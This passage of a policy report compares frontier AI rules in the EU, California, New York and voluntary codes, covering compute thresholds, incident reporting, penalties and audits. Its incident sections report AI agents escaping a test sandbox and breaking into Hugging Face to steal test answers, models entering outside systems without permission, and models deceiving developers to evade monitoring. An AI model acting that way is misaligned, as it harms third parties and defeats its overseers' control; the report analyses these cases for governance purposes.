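Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example generates 2 trillion tokens of text, and a developer uses them to train a smaller model with 8 billion parameters. Training the smaller model takes 9.6 × 10^22 operations, just under the lower EU threshold. For the systemic-risk test, the Commission also counts the computing used to generate the text, unless the text is publicly accessible. That adds about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, because the larger model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it generates. The total is still about a sixth of the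 10^25 threshold. The Commission does not count the 3.6 × 10^25 operations used to train the larger model, although much of the smaller model's ability comes from that training.

Leaving out the compute used to train the teacher makes sense, because otherwise every student of a frontier model would have the full set of duties, including tiny ones that run on a phone. But the omission also means that nobody can tell from compute which students are dangerous, so someone has to test them.

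An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. CSIS attributes the provision to alarm in January 2025 over R1, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The final text dropped the provision. CSIS points out that it would have missed small, powerful models made with other techniques. A Michigan bill would instead cover any model that cost more than $5 million in compute, if its developer had spent over $100 million on models in the previous year.

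### ESM3 and biological models

ESM3 is an AI model that designs proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. This is useful for developing vaccines and treatments, but Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that it could also help someone design a biological weapon. They divide such an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. Based on the model's documentation rather than an experiment, they judge that ESM3 might ease four of these steps, including design and weaponisation. Other researchers they cite think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

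The AI Act probably does not cover ESM3, regardless of how dangerous the model is. The Commission's indicator for a general-purpose model requires it to generate language or to make images or video from text, and ESM3 works with proteins. The guidelines also give models of "physical systems" as an example of what falls outside. The Commission could not designate ESM3 as a systemic risk either, because only general-purpose models are eligible. This seems inconsistent with the Act's annex of designation criteria, which mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output.

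Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission interpret "general-purpose" more broadly, or drop the language requirement from its guidelines. A slower alternative is to amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose.

Dropping the language requirement may not bring the smallest version of ESM3, which anyone can download, under the EU rules, because the model probably falls below the lower compute level too. Qureshi and colleagues put its training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 operations, ten times that level, but this looks like a mistake. The model has 1.4 billion parameters and the dataset has 771 billion tokens, so by the usual formula a single pass through the data takes only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. The published figure is far closer to what the largest version would need, which has 98 billion parameters and is available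 only through an interface with safety filters.

Biological models fall even further short of the American level. Epoch AI searched for biological models above 10^25 operations and found none. A compute level can also cover models that are not obvious tools for making a pathogen, such as the video generators Sora and Veo 3, which Epoch AI thinks probably exceed 10^25. A general compute level works tolerably for language models, which resemble one another, but specialised models need a test based on what they can do.

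### Open-weight models

Releasing a model's weights openly gives more people access and helps outside researchers, but nobody can recall the weights afterwards. If equally capable weights are already available, withholding one more set would achieve little. But if the model has a dangerous ability that no other open model has, the benefits to researchers would have to be very large to justify the risk of a permanent mistake. A sensible rule would therefore be lenient with ordinary open models and strict with the most capable ones.

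The EU exempts providers of open-source models from some of its rules. A provider that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also does not need a representative there. The EU's reasoning is that open models support research and growth, and that publication already provides much of the transparency. But weights reveal little about the training data, so the provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of that data.

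The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. Other models qualify only if their licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute them. A model is disqualified if its licence bans commercial use or requires a separate paid licence above a certain number of users. It is also disqualified if the provider charges for access or hosts it only on a website with paid advertisements. The Commission does allow proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights.

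SB 53 has no exemption for open models. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for copying or modification, so publishing the weights triggers the same transparency report as launching a chatbot.

Neither approach deals well with changes made to a model after release. Retraining a model to remove its refusals takes far less than a third of the original compute, the threshold at which someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider in the EU. Someone who strips the safeguards from a systemic-risk model and uploads the result will therefore usually have no duties under these rules. The threshold is only an indicator, so the Commission could still decide that the change in risk was significant enough to make that person a provider, but it would first have to find them. In practice, the original developer has to allow for such tampering before it publishes the weights.

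### Models used only inside a company

Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, and they may never release some. An unreleased model can still escape control or be stolen.

California's rules partly cover internal use. A large developer's safety framework must address the risks of such use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. The company must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which means giving a third party access for some purpose other than developing or testing the model. Project Glasswing would probably count as deployment, because Anthropic's partners used Mythos to repair their own software.

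The FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to cover internal use in their frameworks and report catastrophic risks from it. The Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend internal use in an emergency.

The EU's position is less clear, because its duties depend on placing a model on the market. The Commission interprets this broadly to include internal use that is essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. A company that screened European job applicants with an unreleased model would be covered, but one that used the model only to design its next model probably would not, since the AI Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The Commission expects a company that intends to sell a model in Europe to assess systemic risks from the start of pre-training, so the gap in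 coverage is widest for powerful research models that a company never intends to sell.

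## The G7 code and other voluntary commitments

Voluntary codes can cover companies and models that the statutes leave out. A company can join regardless of its revenue or training compute, and it can promise to control a research model it never intends to sell. It can also decline to join, or sign and then do very little. Apart from the European Code of Practice, the main codes for frontier models are the G7's Hiroshima code of 2023, the commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026.

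### The Hiroshima code

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, when ChatGPT was six months old. On 30 October they agreed a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Both have 11 points, and the code adds detail on how to carry them out. In shortened form, following the list that CAIDP gives, a developer should:

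1. identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life
2. look for vulnerabilities and misuse after release
3. report publicly on what its systems can and cannot do
4. share information with other organisations, including about incidents
5. adopt policies for governance and risk management, and disclose them
6. invest in security
7. help people to recognise AI-generated content
8. support safety research
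9. use AI on global problems such as climate change and disease
10. support technical standards
11. protect personal data and intellectual property in the material it feeds into its systems

The first six actions resemble the duties in later frontier AI laws. The others are more varied, and the ninth is hardly a safety measure, since a company could satisfy it by building a good medical product, even without safeguards.

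Japan also started a Friends Group for countries that support the process. By August 2026 it had 69 members and the EU, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). A country can join without placing any duty on its companies.

### From the code to a published answer

At first there was no way to tell whether companies followed the code. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find one. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a questionnaire that summer. The G7 agreed on the final version in December, according to a log kept by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The OECD opened it to all developers on 7 February 2025.

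The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* turns the 11 actions into questions on subjects such as risk assessment and incident reporting. The OECD expects each organisation to submit a new report every year.

The code's first action leaves developers much room to decide how to comply. It says they should combine their own tests with independent outside ones, including red teaming, and should attend to weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and threats to democratic values. The 2025 questionnaire included questions on how an organisation classifies, finds and evaluates risks, and how it tests whether a system is fit to leave development.

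Suppose one company answers that it "conducts extensive red teaming with internal and external experts before major releases". A second writes that four outside biologists spent 60 hours testing its latest model and found two ways around its safeguards, one of which it fixed before release. Both companies have answered the question, but readers learn far more from the second answer, including journalists, who can now write about the unfixed flaw. The first answer is therefore safer for the company, and the code sets no minimum amount of testing that would show it to be inadequate. Neither the code nor the questionnaire specifies a test result that should stop a release.

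### Which companies take part

Nineteen organisations reported in the first round in April 2025. In October 2026 the OECD published answers from 31 organisations under version 2.0 of the framework. Seven were Japanese companies in each round, so all the growth came from outside Japan, as 春夏冬 points out.

The increase is weaker evidence about frontier AI than it seems, because Version 2.0 is also open to organisations that only deploy AI or supply systems built with it. Even the first round extended well beyond frontier developers. The 17 first-round reporters that CAIDP names include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also a Canadian telephone company and a preparatory school.

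CAIDP's list does not include Meta, xAI, Nvidia, the French developer Mistral or the leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Amazon is also missing, although it was one of 13 companies that had pledged to report, according to the OECD's *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future*. Two of the 19 organisations in the Japanese count are not on CAIDP's list, so at most two of these missing companies can have reported in the first round.

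The gaps matter because several of the missing companies publish the weights of powerful models, and an account of how they tested those models before release would be especially useful.

### The G7 ministers' meeting of October 2026

G7 digital and technology ministers discussed frontier models again at an online meeting on 20 October 2026, four months after their leaders pledged at Evian to coordinate more closely on advanced AI. As G7 president, France issued a chair's statement. This is weaker than a joint declaration because it gives the chair's account of a discussion and members do not sign it.

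The statement, which 春夏冬 reports from the Japanese government's provisional translation, describes two groups of risks. The first is cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The second is deliberate misuse, for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. The list is narrower than the Hiroshima code's, which also covers harm to democratic values and the labelling of AI-generated content. It is closer to the American definitions of catastrophic risk but doesn't include a casualty figure.

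Ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage before and after a model reaches the market. They also saw a need to coordinate the sharing of information about risks and incidents. They preferred to do this through existing bodies, including the OECD, standards organisations and the international network of government testing institutes, with companies cooperating voluntarily.

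One option in the statement is a dedicated high-level group, which the G7 has not set up, that could coordinate its response to a serious, fast-moving development in frontier AI. The case for it is mostly practical, because four G7 groups already deal with parts of the problem, and they answer to digital ministries, cybersecurity agencies, financial authorities and foreign ministries. If a model began attacking banks, all four would have reason to act, and it isn't obvious who would call the first meeting. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had discussed a new AI safety organisation with other governments in September, but the October statement stops well short of creating one.

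### The Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are more specific than the Hiroshima code. The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Four more companies, including Nvidia, joined later. Several of the signatories are absent from the first G7 reports.

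Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. It would also explain how it tests whether a model is near a threshold and what it does if so. The company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

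That last promise means the Seoul text, unlike the Hiroshima code, sets a condition under which a company must stop. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so it can keep the promise to publish them whether it sets strict limits or ones it never expects to reach.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The accord's title is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

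The two-page text describes four layers of control, which are set out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The text originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Layer | What the company should do | Deadline |
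|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking or entering other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
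| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Board committee | Oversee the other three layers and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to models that a company uses only internally, which European law largely does not cover. Its language about hacking responds to real events. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents.

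A company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have any minimum standards in place, so at first the auditor may have little to measure the controls against. The standards are the company's own, and the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. The deadline for that committee to meet is softer than the others. In the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "will aim to" have the committee meet by then.

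The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that lawmakers might eventually turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless.

Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House event but did not sign. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly proposed the Accord and then drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). A company that helps write its own obligations is unlikely to include any it would find burdensome, but it also cannot easily complain later that they are impractical.

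### Do voluntary codes change what companies do?

Supporters of voluntary codes hope that publicity can partly substitute for penalties. A company publicly makes commitments and reports on how it meets them. Outsiders compare its report with those of its rivals, and the company improves its practices before customers, investors or governments turn against it. This works only if companies care about their reputation, the reports are comparable, and somebody acts on them.

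The Seoul commitments provide the best evidence that reputation matters. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first safety frameworks in February 2025, the month of the deadline. Without a deadline, all three would have been unlikely to finish in the same few days. But the deadline did not get every company to act. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, compared with 20 that had signed the commitments.

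Reputation also depends on the audience. Microsoft reported under the G7 code but did not sign the White House Accord. Meta signed the Accord, and reportedly drafted it, but was not among the first companies listed as reporting under the G7 code. This is possibly because Microsoft sells to foreign governments and large businesses, which may ask about international codes, while in September 2026 Meta had more to gain from pleasing the president. If so, a company will join the codes that its own customers and regulators notice, and may ignore the rest with little consequence.

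Comparability is the weakest part of the argument. At the launch, the OECD wrote that companies could now offer "transparent, comparable information" about their risk management. The common questions let a reader find what each organisation wrote about incidents without searching through 19 differently arranged documents, but they do not make the answers equally detailed or accurate. In December 2025 the G7 ministers asked the OECD to make the published reports easier for users to understand, which suggests that the first round had not been easy to use. The revision may help, but it also makes a company's 2026 answers harder to compare with its answers from a year earlier.

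Outside researchers can do some of the comparing themselves. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight earlier commitments that the Biden administration obtained from 2023 onwards. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

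These scores measure what companies disclosed, and companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security systems. A company with excellent security but no public description of it would score zero. The figure of 17 per cent therefore means that outsiders could not tell whether most companies protect their weights, which is a serious problem for a method that relies on outsiders. The scoring also predates both the Accord and the revised G7 framework.

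A high score would not prove that a code had worked either, because companies tend to sign promises they already keep. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, before anyone asked them to at the Seoul summit, and Anthropic might well have restricted Mythos in 2026 without that summit. To show that a code changed a company's conduct, a researcher would need to know what the company did before it signed, and companies rarely publish that.

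The OECD analysed the first 25 reports in 2025 and planned another review of those it had received by 1 September 2026. Such reviews can describe common practice and point out gaps, but they carry no penalty for a company that tests badly or describes its testing too generously. Under the White House Accord, the board committee receives the auditor's findings, and its members also have a duty to shareholders who may want the model released.

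A report could have an effect in two other ways. To write it, the company has to find out the answers, and it may discover that nobody is responsible for, say, reporting incidents. In the United States, a regulator may also treat a false public promise as deception of consumers, which can give a voluntary statement some legal force. However, this also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

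CAIDP, which belongs to the Hiroshima process's community of partner organisations, called the first reports a meaningful step towards accountability. It also told G7 leaders in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights, and urged them to turn the principles into enforceable law.

Defenders of the codes argue, more modestly, that the codes gave governments and companies common terms for discussing the risks of these models, which they lacked before 2023. These terms cover red teaming, safety frameworks, risk thresholds and incident reports, and legislators could later use them in statutes. On this view, the codes are useful even if compliance is poor, because a company that ignores them still benefits by understanding what the eventual law requires.

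The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which six governments and ten companies signed in November, cites both the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments as groundwork. The October chair's statement goes further and closely follows the first action of the Hiroshima code, which covers identifying, evaluating and mitigating risks across a model's life cycle, both before it is released and while it is on the market.

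Three years after the G7 first agreed on this wording, it still has no common list of tests for developers to run before release, and no common view of which results should prevent a release.

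## Duties to publish safety plans and report incidents

California and the EU now require by law much of what was voluntary under the Seoul commitments, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Developers of the most advanced models must write a safety framework, follow it, and publish at least part of it. They still decide most of what the framework contains, but breaking it can now lead to a fine as well as bad publicity.

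### What a safety framework must contain

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must describe how it approaches ten matters. The main ones are:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- its safeguards, and how it checks that they are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
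- its use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased weights
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- the risks of internal use

The rest concern technical standards, internal governance and updates to the plan, which the company must review every year. With each new model, the company must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved.

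Most of these are duties to describe something. A company that rarely uses outside assessors, for example, could apparently comply by admitting it.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same list, but the company must describe "in detail" how it handles each item, which gives officials some grounds for rejecting a vague answer. The Act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers must file a statement with the office listing their owners and contacts, and they share its costs. The office can also make rules to require further reports, a power no Californian agency has under SB 53.

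The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open models are exempt from some of these duties. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

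Article 55 covers all this in a few lines, and the Code of Practice supplies the detail. A company that does not sign the Code must show by some other means that it complies with the Act (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The Code requires more than the American laws do. Besides defining measurable tiers of capability, a signatory must estimate when it might build a model beyond the highest tier it has reached. It must also decide when in a model's life it will run a lighter round of tests, for example when the model reaches a certain amount of training compute or number of users.

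### What companies may leave out

Both American laws let a company make redactions needed to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Some redactions are clearly sensible, because naming the exact laboratory step a model must not help with would reveal to attackers which step matters. But a company could black out a threshold that is merely embarrassing and call it a trade secret. No Californian official has to approve the redaction, and SB 53 does not require the company to send the state an unredacted copy. The attorney general could demand one in an investigation, which is presumably why the company has to keep it.

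Under the European Code, the AI Office receives the full framework and a report on each model. The public gets a summary only if publishing it would help to assess or reduce systemic risks. European officials therefore see more than Californian officials do, but the European public may see less than the public in California.

Companies can also rewrite their plans. SB 53 and the RAISE Act give a company 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. A company could therefore relax a threshold, release a model that the old threshold would have stopped, and publish the change almost a month later. The transparency report it must publish with the model might reveal the change sooner.

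### A stolen model and a hospital network

California and New York use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four situations:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

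A hypothetical company with $30 billion in annual revenue sells a frontier model in the United States and Europe and has signed the European Code. On 1 March 2027 it discovers that thieves have copied the model's weights. Two months later, the thieves use their copy to break into a German hospital network and shut down its computers. A patient dies after an ambulance has to go to a more distant hospital. On 4 May the police tell the company that the attackers used its model.

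| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, discovered 1 March | No report required | No report required | Report to the AI Office by 6 March |
| Attack, discovered 4 May | Report to the Office of Emergency Services by 19 May | Report to the Department of Financial Services by 7 May | Report to the AI Office by 6 May if the disruption is irreversible, otherwise probably by 9 May |
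| If lives are still in danger | Tell the police or another suitable authority by 5 May | Same as California | No separate deadline |
| What the public learns | Anonymised, combined information in a yearly report | Same as California | The Code requires no publication |

The developer, not the hospital, must make these reports, although California and New York also accept reports from the public. Neither state's law requires the victims to live in the state. California gives the developer 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. New York gives it 72 hours, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait for its own investigation to finish.

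The European deadlines depend on the type of harm. According to Zhang and colleagues, a company has two days to report a "serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure" and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The two-day deadline may not apply if the hospitals restore their computers within a week. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make a company's lawyers less inclined to delay it.

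The largest difference is in March, when the AI Office would learn of the theft, about two months before the attack. The American states would have no right to a report until someone was hurt. The 24-hour rule has the same weakness, because it applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a theft becomes a critical safety incident only when it results in death or injury. Read literally, the duty to warn urgently about the hospitals would begin after the first casualty. A company might even then argue that the attack, not the theft, caused the patient's death.

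Californian reports go through the state's cybersecurity centre. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes this channel as confidential. A report need only give the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. State officials may pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but it is exempt from public-records laws in both states. The hospital attack would appear in the yearly reports no earlier than January 2028, without the company's name. The public would probably learn much more about it from journalists or the hospital.

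### The Hugging Face attack

An incident in July 2026 tested the American definition. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with the usual safety filters switched off. It ran them in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that AI agents built on two models, one unreleased, exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test.

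Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause five days later. At a state hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Yet it looks like the kind of event that a reporting law should cover.

Arnold and Llerena explain that only the provision on deception could apply, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agents broke the rules of their test, but whether they deceived OpenAI depends on whether they tried to hide what they were doing. The exclusion for tests might not apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking skill and probably not to provoke an attack on an outside company. The hardest requirement to meet is "materially increased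 catastrophic risk", because stealing test answers is far less serious than causing mass casualties.

More fundamentally, the company would have to settle these questions before it knew whether to report, even though reports are meant to help officials settle them. Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report thefts of model weights and losses of control even when nobody is hurt, along with unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities or failed safeguards. To limit the burden, they would allow slower, combined reports for less urgent cases. That seems reasonable, since a company that tests dangerous models every day may have many minor incidents.

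Even under a broader definition, no reporting deadline would start to run until the company noticed the incident. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the California Attorney General's Office filed against OpenAI in November, recounts OpenAI's claim that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law's scope was narrow partly by choice. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, late changes to the bill included limiting some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm.

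### Penalties

The maximum fines differ enormously. For the invented company with $30 billion in revenue, they work out as follows.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher: here $900 million | 11 days |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 18 minutes for the first, 53 minutes for each later one |
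| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 18 minutes |

California would have to fine the company for 900 separate violations to reach the European maximum. The bill originally allowed fines of $10 million per violation, according to the same Assembly analysis, but that would have been only about three hours' revenue. For a company of this size, the American fines matter mainly because of the lawsuit and publicity that come with them. A company that only just meets California's revenue threshold of $500 million would lose a modest 0.2 per cent of its yearly revenue per violation.

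SB 53 does not make clear whether a company that publishes its framework 90 days late has committed one violation or 90, so the penalty depends largely on how a court counts. The Great American AI Act, the draft federal bill that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have treated each day as a separate violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under that rule, the same delay could cost the company $90 million.

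Both state laws impose some duties on frontier developers below the revenue threshold, but their penalty sections cover only large developers. Only each state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, so the hospital or the patient's family could not use either law against the company.

The European figure is a maximum, and the Commission must keep any fine proportionate. The Code is voluntary, so the Commission cannot fine a company just for departing from it and would have to show a breach of the AI Act itself. A signatory that ignored its own framework would still have trouble arguing that it had complied with the Act.

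### Whistleblowers

Outsiders can rarely check whether a company follows its framework, so enforcement depends heavily on employees who report problems. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, but not disclosures to journalists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on what they have done about it.

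In court, an employee has to show only that a report probably contributed to their dismissal, not that it was the only reason. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

The law's weakness is that it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the Assembly analysis, legislators also removed contractors from coverage, who do much of the industry's testing. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised the late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards that critics had sought.

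California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach of SB 53, so "illusion" is a little strong, but the law leaves gaps. Suppose a salesperson in the invented case learned of the theft in March and told the attorney general. The company had no duty to report a theft that had hurt nobody, so there was no breach to reveal, and a salesperson is not a covered employee under SB 53. A security engineer who reported the same facts would have a better claim to protection if they reasonably believed the stolen model posed a catastrophic risk.

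The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. CSIS compared nine frameworks and found only one other without whistleblower protections. Illinois protects whistleblowers. In Europe, signatories of the Code promise not to retaliate against them, and the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

### Enforcement in 2026

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of violating the law by breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The group argued that if the wording of the commitments was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the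 state's laws.

Nine months later, on 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta brought the state's large case, suing OpenAI under older laws over the Hugging Face attack. He alleged that the company had misled the public about its safeguards and ignored signs that its agents were escaping. The complaint's opening page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 allows only fines, while the older laws let a court order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

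According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but it had publicly disclosed only 27. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, they would owe $400,000 together. The total could be much higher if the court instead counted a violation for every customer who saw a misleading statement.

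The gap between 80 and 27 is the best evidence so far of what disclosure rules miss. The larger number came out because the attorney general had the power to investigate, and according to the complaint, OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents. These are still allegations, and OpenAI says the July attack did not affect its customers' data or services.

The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. That month, the AI Accountability Lab counted 20 missing summaries of training data, which gave the Commission an obvious place to start. The Commission can begin by asking a company for documents without announcing it, so the public may not learn of a case until it is well advanced. New York cannot enforce the RAISE Act until January.

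### Does disclosure work?

The best argument for these laws is that they make companies' promises enforceable. A company that broke its Seoul commitments risked little more than criticism. Under SB 53, a company violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework, even if no harm results, or if it makes a materially false statement about how it follows the framework. For example, because OpenAI had to publish its commitments, an outside group, the Midas Project, could compare them with what the company did and report the difference to the attorney general.

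Brookings says disclosure is also meant to build the evidence that later regulation will need, without halting the technology's development in the meantime. This is sensible if regulators receive that evidence, but in 2026 California's emergency office had no right to a report on the year's best-known incident. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, considers the law's narrow scope a mistake. Legislators could correct it by changing a few definitions, so it is more a reason to amend the law than to abandon disclosure.

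The objection that companies choose their own limits is harder to answer. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, complained to Fortune (2026) of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) described the regime as foundational but limited, and questioned whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk.

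Enforcement may make the plans vaguer, because companies can now be fined for breaking specific promises. New York's demand for detail and the European Code's measurable tiers both encourage more specific plans, but a detailed plan can still set lenient limits.

The EU partly remedies this. Article 55 requires companies to reduce systemic risks, not just describe how they do it, so the Commission could find that a company had kept every promise in its framework and still broken the law. The attorneys general of California and New York could not find that under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, however lax the company's limits were.

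## Independent checks on safety claims

A company that writes its own safety plan and then reports on how well it followed the plan is assessing itself. Outsiders can check its work in three ways, and people call all three audits. In a compliance audit, outsiders check whether the company did what it promised in its plan. In an adequacy assessment, they judge whether the plan is good enough to keep the risk acceptable. In model testing, they run the model themselves to see what it can do.

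Suppose a company promises not to release any model that scores above 80 on a test of how much it can help with biological weapons. Its newest model scores 78, so the company releases it. A compliance auditor would confirm that the company ran the test and kept to its limit. An adequacy assessor might object that the limit is too high because a model scoring 70 can already help a novice. A tester who was better at prompting the model might get a score of 88, which would mean the company and its auditor had both relied on a score that was too low.

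| Text or body | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment | Outside model testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | Not required | Not required | Not required; the company describes any it uses |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly, from 2028 | Not required | Same as California and New York |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yearly, for large developers | By a licensed IVO, for very large developers | Depends on the IVO's methods |
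| EU Code of Practice | By the AI Office, not a private auditor | By the AI Office | Required, with two exceptions |
| CAISI and AISI | No | No | If the company agrees |

### Illinois SB 315

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The compute and revenue thresholds are the same as California's.

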